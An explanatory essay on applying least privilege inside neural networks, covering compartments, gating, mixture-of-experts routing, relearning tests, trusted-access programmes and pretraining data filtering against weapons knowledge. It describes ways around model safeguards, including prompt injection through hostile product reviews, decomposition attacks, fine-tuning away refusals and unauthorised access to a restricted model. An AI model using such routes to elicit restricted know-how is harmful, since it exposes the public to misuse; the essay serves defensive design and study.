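# Least privilege inside a neural network as a security design goal

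## The security ideas and the parts of a neural network

Least privilege is a rule of computer security that gives each part of a system only the access its task requires. A program that prints invoices can read the invoices and reach the printer, but it cannot open the payroll. Engineers have applied the rule to users, programs and whole machines for half a century, but mostly not to the inside of large language models. A model is one large collection of numbers, and every user's request goes to the same collection. The model may use some of the same numbers to help with a birthday card and to answer a question about growing a pathogen.

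Several research groups have tried to apply least privilege inside the network. In their designs, sensitive knowledge sits in identifiable components that run only for authorised requests. A *compartment* is a set of components meant to hold one kind of sensitive knowledge, which an operator can switch off or remove as a unit. The *core* is the part of the network that runs for everyone, and the *gate* is whatever determines which compartments may run for each request. Judging these designs requires some knowledge of security engineering and of how a language model computes.

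### Least privilege and its neighbours

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave the usual statement of least privilege, that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or attack to what the failing part could reach. Another reason was that when someone misuses a privilege, auditors need to inspect only the programs that hold it.

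The paper lists eight design principles, and two besides least privilege are important here. *Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a simple way to do this for a computer's memory, using an extra piece of hardware between the processor and the memory. It holds two numbers, the lowest address the running program may use and how many locations it may use from there. If those numbers are 5,000 and 1,000, a request for address 7,200 fails, whatever the program's code is. The program cannot change the two numbers, because the hardware accepts new ones only from a supervisor program.

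Under *fail-safe defaults*, a system refuses all access except what it explicitly permits. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* compares this to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter and insiders may use only in an emergency. The 1975 argument for the principle is that people are more likely to notice its mistakes. A mistake in a rule that grants permission tends to keep out a legitimate user, who complains, whereas a mistake in a rule that excludes people tends to let the wrong person in, which can go unnoticed for years.

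### Splitting a program in two

*Privilege separation* applies least privilege within a single program, so it is the security idea closest to what the network designs attempt. OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote machines, is an example. In its older form, the process that handled an incoming connection kept superuser powers, meaning full control of the machine, for as long as the connection lasted. It needed them for a few jobs, such as proving the server's identity with a private key. But it also parsed whatever strangers sent over the network, so one error in the parsing code could give a stranger control of the machine.

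*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) splits the program in two. A privileged process, the monitor, starts an unprivileged child that handles all the network traffic. When the child needs a privileged operation, it sends the monitor a request. If the current stage of the login permits the request, the monitor carries it out and returns the result. If the request is outside the permitted list, the monitor shuts down. The child never receives the private key. It can only request a signature, which the monitor provides only once before login.

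The split required changing about 950 of 44,000 lines and adding roughly 3,000, and it caused no significant slowdown. Provos and colleagues then reviewed known security holes in OpenSSH and found that the split would have contained them, including one in a third-party compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have caught.

The child also runs in a *sandbox*, which limits what a program can touch even after an attacker has taken it over. Before login, the child can access only one empty directory, and it cannot create files there. The developers of OpenSSH later made the whole arrangement mandatory. However, a sandbox blocks only the actions it was built to block. An attacker who controls the child can still open local network connections, and Provos and colleagues leave that problem to other tools.

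The *trusted computing base* is the hardware, software and people that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. After the split, 8,391 lines of code, about 32 per cent of the total with libraries, still run with privilege, and an error in any of them could undo the protection. The base also includes the operating system's kernel, which keeps the two processes apart, and the administrators who hold the superuser password. The split helps because it shrinks the part that needs intensive auditing. For a neural network, how much of the network itself belongs to the base is a difficult question, because nobody can audit billions of weights line by line.

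### Capability tokens and the confused deputy

A *capability token* is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. One example is the Unix file descriptor, the handle that a process holds on an open file. When a logged-in user needs a terminal, OpenSSH's child process cannot create one, so the monitor creates it and passes the child the open descriptor. The child can then use that terminal but still cannot open others. A capability system is an operating system that grants all access through such tokens.

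The best-known argument for such systems is a story in *The Confused Deputy* that Hardy calls nearly true. A compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write to files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the company's billing records.

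The loss happened without a break-in. The user had chosen an ordinary option, and the compiler's code had been correct until the staff granted the licence. Hardy traces the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own licence and the user's permissions, which it could not keep separate. Tymshare tried adding a system call to switch between the two, but soon had programs that needed more than two. Capability tokens avoid this problem. The compiler would hold a token for the statistics file, and the user would give it a token for the output file. A user without a token for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it, even if they knew its name.

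A language model that holds sensitive knowledge and takes text from anyone is in a similar position to the compiler. It has access to everything in its weights on every request, while the user supplies only words, which, like file names, can identify what the user wants but don't carry permission to access it.

The word "capability" has two meanings in this area, which can cause confusion. In Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary it is "an unforgeable ticket", but in machine learning it means something a model can do. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) propose least privilege for language models in *No More, No Less*, and use the machine-learning sense when they write that after safety training and filtering "the base model still retains the underlying capability". Calling the ticket a *capability token* and the thing a model can do an *ability* helps keep the two meanings separate.

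### Around the model and inside it

Security firms already apply least privilege to AI products, mostly to what surrounds the model. NCC Group, which tests AI applications by attacking them, gives typical advice in *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*. Its starting point is that anyone who can put text in front of a model can steer its output. Suppose a shopping assistant can change account settings and also reads public product reviews. A hostile review may contain instructions, and the model cannot reliably tell them from the developer's. NCC Group therefore recommends that the application withhold the account functions whenever a review is in the prompt. Each function call should also carry the user's own session credentials, so that the server refuses by default. The firm warns against a check that developers must remember to add after each call, because if they forget one, the call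 is allowed.

These measures limit what a model can do to other systems, but not what it can write. Even if the model has no tools, files or network connection, a user can still ask it a question and read the answer.

Rauba and colleagues instead define privilege as the internal computation that a request can reach while the model produces its answer. They contrast this with the deployment stack, which consists of the system prompts, tool restrictions, filters and refusal rules around a model. In their view, these outer controls leave the relevant computations in the weights, where some prompt may still trigger them. Limits inside the model would not replace the outer controls, since isolating a model's virology knowledge, for example, would not stop an assistant from emptying the wrong mailbox.

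### How a transformer computes

Nearly all large language models are transformers. The model receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Its *weights* are the numbers set during training. The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion of them. A *forward pass* is one run of the calculation from input tokens to prediction.

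The most relevant description of that calculation is in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with tens of thousands of entries in large models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two stages. In the first, several *attention heads* run in parallel and copy information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. The second is an *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Each of its *neurons* takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, applies a simple non-linear function, and outputs its own fixed list of numbers multiplied by the result.

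Each head and MLP adds its output to the token's vector rather than replacing it. The running total is called the *residual stream*. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a score for every possible next token.

Training compares those scores with the token that came next and computes a *gradient*, which gives the direction and rate at which a small change to each weight would alter the error. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. *Fine-tuning* continues this process from the trained weights on a smaller, chosen body of text, and full fine-tuning can change every weight.

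### One vector that everything shares

The split in OpenSSH works only because the kernel keeps one process out of another's memory. A transformer has no such barrier. Every component reads from the residual stream and adds to it, and no hardware or software checks whether it is allowed to. Another of the 1975 principles is to minimise the mechanisms that users share, because anything shared can carry information between them. The residual stream is close to an extreme case of such sharing, since every component uses it.

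Suppose the stream holds two numbers and starts at (0, 0). A component of the core writes (2, 1), and a component that holds sensitive knowledge writes (1, 3). The stream now holds their sum, (3, 4). A later component, the reader, computes twice the first number plus the second and gets 10.

| Situation | Core component writes | Sensitive component writes | Stream | Reader's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
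| Both run | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | (3, 4) | 10 |
| Sensitive component off | (2, 1) | nothing | (2, 1) | 5 |
| Sensitive component off, core trained further | (3, 4) | nothing | (3, 4) | 10 |

The reader receives only (3, 4), which does not show which component contributed what, so a check at the reader could not let the core's share through and block the rest. The designer has to act earlier, by keeping the sensitive component from running, and the second row shows that this works. In the third row, somebody has fine-tuned the core to write (3, 4) by itself, so the reader still gets 10 with the switch off. How serious this is depends on whether the attacker can only send prompts or can also retrain the weights.

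Components can avoid interfering with each other. If the core writes (2, 0), the sensitive component writes (0, 3), and the reader doubles the first number and ignores the second, the result is 4 whether or not the sensitive component runs. Real networks have room for this separation. Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head uses a small slice of the stream and can easily write where another head does not. But only the current weights keep the two components separate. If training changes the reader so that it also adds the second number, the result becomes 7, whereas a memory guard would have blocked that read.

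The stream also has little spare room. Elhage and colleagues note that one MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the entries by about a hundred to one. The entries are not assigned to particular components. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so an address check of the 1975 kind would have no natural addresses to check. Whatever a component writes stays in the stream until another component cancels it, and in the meantime attention heads can carry it to later tokens.

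The same addition also affects where knowledge ends up during training. If the right answer in the top row of the table were 12, the reader's 10 would fall short by 2. Raising the stream's first number by one would add 2 to the result, and raising the second by one would add 1. These effects are the same whichever component raises the number, so the core and sensitive components receive identical gradients at their outputs. Their weights may still change by different amounts because the components respond to different inputs, but nothing in ordinary training steers sensitive knowledge toward the component meant to hold it. To put it there, a designer has to intervene in training or keep the data separate.

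Some recent models no longer have a single stream. *DeepSeek-V4* widens it to four parallel lanes, with learned weights that set how much each layer reads from and writes to each lane and how much the lanes mix. The four lanes resemble the start of a partition. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses them. A typical attention or MLP stage uses about two of the four. The first 22 layers read mostly from lanes 0 and 1, and the remaining 21 read mostly from lanes 2 and 3. Removing all mixing between lanes in the first 22 layers raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 41 per cent, while doing so in the later layers raised it by 1.9 per cent.

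So the lanes run almost separately through half the network. A designer might be able to turn them into compartments, but they are not compartments now. Every lane is dominant somewhere, and the stages often read mainly from one lane and write mainly to another, which moves information between lanes even where direct mixing has nearly stopped. DeepSeek added the lanes to improve the model and keep its training stable, and no rule reserves any lane for a particular use.

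### Parts that already come apart

Two common mechanisms let an operator detach parts of a network or leave them idle, and most designs for least privilege build on one of these mechanisms or a similar one.

One is the *LoRA adapter*. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, wanted a cheaper way to fine-tune. They freeze a weight matrix W₀ and train a small addition beside it, so that an input x produces

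h = W₀x + BAx

where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. Their shared inner dimension, the *rank*, can be tiny. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size found in the language model GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while a rank-4 adapter for it has 98,304. For the whole of GPT-3, adapting some of the attention matrices at rank 4, the file to store shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

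W₀ never changes, which is useful for access control because an operator who leaves the adapter out gets back exactly the original model. The operator can also *merge* the adapter by storing W₀ + BA as a single matrix, which saves time on every request but removes the boundary between the adapter and the frozen model. Hu and colleagues mention the alternative of keeping adapters separate and choosing among them for each request, which is slower. Even then, leaving out an adapter withholds only what training put into it, and not anything the frozen model had already learned about the subject.

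The other is the *mixture-of-experts* layer. As *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) sets it out, such a layer replaces the single MLP with n parallel ones, the *experts*, plus a *router* that scores them for each token. The k experts with the highest scores run, and the layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h)

summed over those k, where h is the token's vector, Eᵢ is the i-th expert and gᵢ is the weight the router gives it. An expert outside the top k does not run and adds nothing. Each layer of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 384 such experts, of which six run for any token, and one shared expert that always runs. About 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights are active at a time, or 3 per cent.

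Companies already use this kind of routing at full scale to leave most of a network idle. In the standard design, as *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes it, the router is a learned matrix that multiplies the token's vector to produce the scores. Training adjusts the matrix towards choices that improve prediction. In its first three layers, DeepSeek's model instead picks experts by a fixed formula from the token's identity, so a network can evidently train well with some of its routing imposed from outside. Under both methods, the sender's identity can affect the choice of experts only if it appears in the text, which the sender may well have written.

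## What is protected, from whom, and what counts as a bypass

Senders can claim anything about themselves in a prompt, so a gate needs information from outside the prompt. The gate's effectiveness depends on what it protects and how much of the system an attacker can reach.

### Dangerous know-how and private data

Dangerous know-how, such as advanced virology or writing software exploits, is mostly not secret. Rauba and colleagues accept that the information exists elsewhere, but they worry that a model can explain it step by step to people who lack the education it used to require. It hardly matters which documents the model learned from, because a model that never read a paper on some pathogen could still do harm if it can work out the method from general microbiology.

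Private or licensed training data, such as a hospital's patient records or a publisher's archive, is different because its owner sets terms for its use, and the harm comes from those particular data reaching the wrong person. A model cannot use general medical knowledge to work out what one patient's biopsy showed. If only one compartment learned from the records, they are inaccessible as long as that compartment stays off.

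The natural requirement for such data is *non-interference*, which means that data a user may not access has no effect on what that user receives. Even a faint effect can matter, because an outsider might infer that someone was a patient if the model is slightly more fluent about that person than about strangers. An owner who withdraws permission to use licensed data will also want the operator to delete the component, not just leave it idle.

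Non-interference is a poor fit for know-how. It is harmless if a restricted virology paper improved the model's grammar, and a model that no restricted paper ever influenced may still be able to help with a weapon. Protecting know-how therefore depends mainly on what the model can do, rather than on where the data went, which is the main concern for private data.

### What an attacker can reach

Most attackers can only write prompts. They can rephrase a request, lie about their profession, or ask the same thing repeatedly. They can also replace a plainly harmful question with a series of mundane ones. Wybitul (2025) describes these *decomposition attacks* in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*. For example, instead of asking how to modify a virus so that the immune system misses it, an attacker might ask a series of questions that an immunology student could also ask, such as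 which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise.

Some attackers can also fine-tune the model through an interface. They upload training examples and can then use the altered model, but the weights stay on the company's machines. They can try to train away refusals or to train the core on knowledge that was confined to the compartment. The company can screen the uploads and limit which weights the training may change.

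An attacker who shares a server with other users has different opportunities. To save time, servers process several people's requests in one batch and reuse stored intermediate results. If the server switches compartments on separately for each request, a bookkeeping error could apply one user's permissions to another user's tokens. Response times might also reveal which components other people's requests are using. This attacker is not strictly stronger than one who can fine-tune, so the ranking is only rough.

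An attacker who holds the weights, whether stolen or openly released, no longer faces a gate and can run any component, read every intermediate number and fine-tune for as long as their budget allows. If the file includes the compartment, they can use it unless the designer has made it useless without a secret key. If the company deleted the compartment before the weights got out, the attacker has to rebuild the ability from the core.

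An insider who controls the gate can mark an account as authorised without attacking the network. No arrangement of weights prevents this, since the model runs what the gate permits. Ordinary remedies apply, such as logs and a second person's approval for each grant. The gate and its administrators are part of the trusted computing base in any design of this type.

### One question, asked twice

Suppose a company keeps virology in a compartment, and two people ask the question about surface proteins. One works at a vetted laboratory, so the gate lets the compartment run and they get an expert's answer. The other is a member of the public, so the compartment stays off. If the server enforces this correctly, the company has an *execution guarantee*, an assurance that the compartment did not run. But the public user may still get a decent answer, because the core was trained on biology textbooks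 that discuss antibodies.

*Absence of ability* is a stronger claim than an execution guarantee. It means the model cannot perform a task even when an attacker works to elicit it. What counts as a bypass depends on which of the two the designer promises. An execution guarantee fails when an unauthorised request makes the compartment run, but it still holds if the core gives a useful answer from its own knowledge. Absence of ability fails if the attacker gets the result by any route, including retraining the core.

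Engineers can check an execution guarantee by inspecting the server's code, much as they would check a memory guard. A claim that the model lacks an ability covers every possible prompt and every possible course of further training. Nobody can check all of those, so researchers attack the model and report how hard it was to elicit the ability. An execution guarantee provides most of what the owner needs for private records that only the compartment has seen, but it is much less useful for virology.

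Anthropic sells two products that resemble this example, but without the compartment. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the publicly available Fable 5.2 and the Mythos 5.2 offered to vetted organisations are "the same underlying model" with different safeguards. The public product therefore has the ability in its weights, and the safeguards keep it from the public only when they recognise a restricted request.

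### The relearning test

In a *relearning test*, a tester fine-tunes a restricted model on sensitive data to measure how much training it takes to restore the restricted ability. The tester starts with *forget data*, whose effect on the model should be removable, and *retain data*, on which the model must still perform well. The tester scores the restricted model on questions about the forget data, fine-tunes it on a sample of that data, and scores it again at intervals. The later questions should cover facts outside the sample, because otherwise the test may only measure what the model just learned from the sample.

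The scores mean little without a comparison, since any capable model learns some virology when trained on it. The best comparison is a model trained from the start without the forget data. In an invented example, the unrestricted model answers 80 per cent of the questions, and the restricted and comparison models both answer 30 per cent. If 100 training examples bring the restricted model to 75 per cent but the comparison model only to 35, the knowledge was still in the restricted model's weights. If both reach 35, the restriction worked about as well as never having used the data, at least against that attack.

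Some methods that appear to work fail this test. Wybitul notes that many attempts at *unlearning*, which means removing knowledge after training, only mask the knowledge. The test requires training a second large model for comparison, which is expensive, and an attacker might succeed with examples or training settings that the tester didn't try. A good result doesn't make relearning impossible, but it shows that an attacker would need about as much data and computing as they would to teach the subject to a model that had never seen it.

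When the protected information is private records, the tester needs to train the model on some patients' records and ask about other patients, because an attacker who already has a patient's file gains nothing by teaching it to the model. The test matters mainly for attackers who can fine-tune the model or who hold its weights. A company that never releases its weights and offers no fine-tuning might reasonably accept a poor result, though it would be relying on nobody stealing the weights.

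### How companies restrict access now

Refusal training adjusts the weights so that the model declines certain requests. The model then relies on the prompt and the chat history to judge whether a request is legitimate, but Wybitul points out that the user can fabricate both.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that examine requests and answers, worked on Fable 5, an earlier public model. When a classifier detected a restricted biology task, the system sent the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. At launch Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. A revised classifier in August 2026 cut these diversions by about 85 per cent. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, which left Fable 5 unusable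 for professional drug development.

The classifier's task is hard because good and bad projects can involve the same work. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic's other example is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

Sending a request to a second model protects only to the extent that the second model is less capable. On a protein-design test, Anthropic reports scores of 85.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6 per cent for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Because the gap is so small, Opus 5.5 needs safeguards too, and it has them.

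Both large American developers also run *trusted-access programmes*, which give vetted users stronger models or looser safeguards. OpenAI announced its programme for security work in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) and now takes applications from businesses under the name Daybreak. In *Request Daybreak Access*, it asks for identification and details of professional use, and warns that these measures will not prevent all misuse.

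GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's specialised family of models for biology. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), it launched for American enterprise customers in April and opened to eligible organisations worldwide in September. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. Discovery covers everyday work, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and has stricter monitoring. Research covers frontier work with newer models, and approval for Discovery does not carry over to it.

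Individual users also need permission. OpenAI tells administrators of Enterprise workspaces to leave the model off for ordinary members and turn it on for a special role, which is a fail-safe default. However, another role can still grant a permission that one role withholds, so an administrator has to check every role a person holds.

Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to partners including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In October 2026 it widened access for other security professionals, under the rules in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

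The programme now has three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Applicants prove their identity, describe their security work and attest to their own security controls. Individuals can get only the Defense tier. Anthropic and the US government together review every new applicant for the Specialized tier. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program gives biologists more permissive safeguards.

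These programmes decide who may have access to what, but they still enforce those decisions mostly outside the model. A compartment inside the model could use the same list of approved users and enforce it by keeping its weights inactive for everyone else.

### Wybitul's proposal

Wybitul proposes tying access to particular kinds of content to verified credentials. Experts would first sort a field into categories by risk. In the pathogen biology example, basic knowledge is open to all, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and information on viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. When the model's output falls into a restricted category, the system checks the user's credentials. If the user lacks the required one, the system refuses and names the missing verification. In borderline cases, it might answer but keep fuller logs.

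Sorting the knowledge would take substantial work because existing rules mostly classify whole organisms or compounds, whereas this scheme would have to separate, for example, how to obtain a pathogen from how to grow and purify it. Wybitul finds the Chemical Weapons Convention somewhat encouraging because it lists precursors as well as finished weapons, but concedes that some harmful projects may consist of parts that harmless work also needs.

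The system also has to recognise the category. Training a separate model for each set of permissions would keep the knowledge physically absent, but could mean maintaining dozens of models. An outside classifier is practical, but it is often weaker than the model it monitors, and attackers can exploit that difference. Wybitul's more original suggestion is to put small expert modules inside the generator, one for each category. Developers would unlearn the restricted knowledge from a base model, then train a new model to imitate it, confining what it learns from each category's examples to that category's module. When the model uses its virology module, for example, an external mechanism detects the activation, checks the user's authorisation in a database, and stops the model if the user has none.

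An attacker who kept the module from activating would escape detection but lose access to the virology knowledge, so the attack would fail. This argument assumes that only the module contains that knowledge. If the core kept enough of it to be useful, a prompt could still produce an answer without activating the module or triggering the check. Wybitul has not built the system and calls the method entirely theoretical.

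The module in this scheme also runs before anyone checks the credentials, so the scheme mainly detects unauthorized use rather than preventing it. A stricter version would make the module unavailable from the start to users without the credential, so that a detection failure would not expose it.

To assess the burden on users, Wybitul considers a deliberately crude system that requires verification for every query about pathogens. A keyword search of topics in a million Claude conversations suggests that this would affect 0.85 per cent of them. The burden would fall unevenly, since a working microbiologist would face the check all day. Anthropic tried something similar at full scale with its broad block on biology, and spent the following weeks narrowing it.

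### Credentials against stated purposes

The scheme assumes that credentials are harder to fake than a stated purpose, which seems right. A false purpose takes one sentence to write, and the attacker can try another if it fails. A biosafety certificate can be checked with an outside body, and even a basic identity check gives investigators a name. Wybitul claims no more than that for the identity checks, which are mainly for audit trails and deterrence.

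A credential shows who someone is, but a qualified person can still have bad intentions. To judge purpose, OpenAI and Anthropic therefore both ask on their application forms what the applicant does. A reviewer can at least check the answer against other evidence, which a model reading a prompt usually cannot do.

Attackers can also use someone else's genuine credentials. Anthropic has given Defense members until 15 December 2026 to adopt login methods that resist phishing and to stop using API keys, the passwords that programs use to connect. OpenAI forbids customers to share credentials or pass the model on to outsiders. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, even though access was restricted to a list of approved companies.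 They may or may not have used someone else's credentials.

The premise looks weakest against governments. Anthropic cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state can issue real certificates to its own laboratory, or compel a legitimate laboratory to hand over its access. Credentials should protect much better against a lone amateur than against a state.

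### Who gets left out

Any list of approved users can be unfair, and the people it excludes may have no way to find out why. Wybitul acknowledges that some certificates do not exist in every country, and suggests manual approval for researchers who cannot get one. OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind accepts only laboratories at US universities. Anthropic considers the legal environment an organisation operates in and the risk that someone could compel it to share access. These concerns are defensible, but they can count against a careful scientist because of where the laboratory is.

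Governments can also impose limits on who may use a model. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* describes a US order that required Anthropic to block certain models for foreign users without a licence. In response, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public and halted the rollout of Mythos 5, while some Glasswing members kept Mythos Preview. The government later lifted the controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it to some US organisations.

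Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) makes the commercial version of the complaint, that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm that fails the review may have to compete with one that passed. Carter, in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, recommends matching access to each tool's risk, balancing security against equitable access, and using "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied criteria" to decide who is legitimate. Anthropic publishes the factors it considers but not their weights, so a rejected applicant would struggle to tell whether Anthropic had applied them consistently.

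Approved users also give up some privacy, because tying real names to requests creates a record of who asked about what. Wybitul warns of surveillance and leaks. Mythos models require 30 days of data retention by default.

Compartments would not fix an unfair access list, and they could make its errors harder to get around. A wrongly excluded researcher can sometimes get a useful answer past an imperfect classifier, but not from a component that never runs. Compartments might also allow narrower grants. A laboratory that cannot justify access to a whole top tier could perhaps justify access to one subject, if the network can keep that subject separate from the rest.

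## Models that never saw the sensitive data

The surest way to keep a subject out of a model's weights is to keep it out of the training text. In *data filtering*, developers remove documents on a sensitive subject before training starts, then train on the rest. Because the model never learns the subject, nobody can switch that knowledge on by mistake, and a thief who copies the weights can't recover it from them. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) use the term gold standard for training a separate model of this kind for each group of users, and they judge their own design by how closely it matches those models.

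Filtering private records can be simple. A hospital knows which files are its own, so leaving them out takes no judgement. A model trained without them fully satisfies non-interference, provided the rest of the training text contains no copies. Dangerous know-how is harder to filter because it is scattered through papers, textbooks and web pages. A developer who wants to exclude it needs software that can find it among hundreds of millions of documents.

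### Building a filter

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered training data in two stages. In the first, they had a language model pick out technical terms from 15,231 papers on biology that might bear on weapons, and kept the 6,178 terms that were much rarer in other biology papers. They treated any document containing at least two of these terms as suspect. In the second, they ran a small text classifier on the suspect documents and kept those it classified as harmless. Building and running both stages took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training the model.

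In a test that included web pages, the keyword list caught 98 per cent of the sensitive documents (its *recall*), and 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were actually sensitive (its *precision*). Used alone, it removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. The precision figure is only a rough guide to the web as a whole, because the test contained a lot of biology and its web pages were ones the list had already flagged.

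False alarms remove ordinary scientific text from the training data, while misses leave sensitive text for the model to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues could reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. In a final stage of training, which used more scientific text, the keyword list alone removed 9.4 per cent of documents. Adding the classifier's review reduced this to 5 per cent, and a version that required stronger evidence removed 2 per cent. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little, much as a fail-safe default refuses access in doubtful cases.

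A classifier that does well in tests can still make a poor filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report an experiment at Anthropic on filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six classifiers on documents written by a language model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a set of written rules did best. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model knew slightly more about these weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

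Harmless documents can also contain a few sensitive lines. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore filters individual tokens. The model either reads the sensitive tokens without learning to predict them, or sees a placeholder in their place. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

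These results depend on accurate labels. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens, and the filter quickly became less effective when they deliberately added more errors. Flagging more tokens made up for a poor classifier but made the model worse at everything else, and only larger models recovered most of that loss.

Rathi and Radford found that models trained with placeholders learned to refuse medical questions about twice as readily as the unfiltered model, even though they knew less about medicine and a model has to recognise a dangerous question to refuse it. However, they were poor at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another. An operator who wants different rules for neurology and infectious disease would need something other than the filtered model to tell the two apart.

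### What filtering removes

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They measured sensitive knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Some questions can be answered correctly without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent, and three other language models all got 405 questions right without seeing the question text. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped those 405 questions and also used a harder format, in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare them.

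| Test | No filter | Keyword list throughout | Keyword list, with classifier review in the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio without the guessable questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing gives 25 per cent on the first two rows, so the filtered models did essentially no better than chance in the harder format, while their general knowledge hardly changed. But there was little sensitive knowledge for filtering to remove, because O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it reached about 50 per cent on the original test. A much stronger model might infer more from the text that a filter leaves in.

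Accuracy fell less in Anthropic's experiment, from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent on questions about weapons, where guessing would again score 25 per cent. Chen and colleagues call this a 33 per cent reduction, measured against the model's original margin over chance. They found no significant loss on harmless tests. They did not try to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning or prompting, so the experiment gives little evidence of whether a determined attacker could recover it.

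Other companies filter too, but usually give few details. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the big companies "are incredibly secretive" about this stage of training.

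O'Brien and colleagues then tested relearning by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 papers from the sensitive field, twice through, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted relearning better than the alternatives in all but one of the comparisons. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of sensitive material, but it had no effect on the filtered models, which had no hidden knowledge to recover.

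Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for the same kind of filter. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as much fine-tuning to catch up as one that had unlearned medicine after training. When the filter instead replaced individual medical tokens with placeholders, the model needed 13 times as much. The protection from filtering therefore seems to depend heavily on how thorough the filter is.

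### Filtering viruses out of protein models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a *protein language model* is a transformer trained on such chains instead of sentences. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The models rarely have safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards on 1.4 per cent of biological models other than large language models.

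Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested filtering on protein language models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026). They trained models of an existing design, ESM-2, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. The full dataset held about 49.5 million protein sequences. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.1 per cent of the total. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8 per cent.

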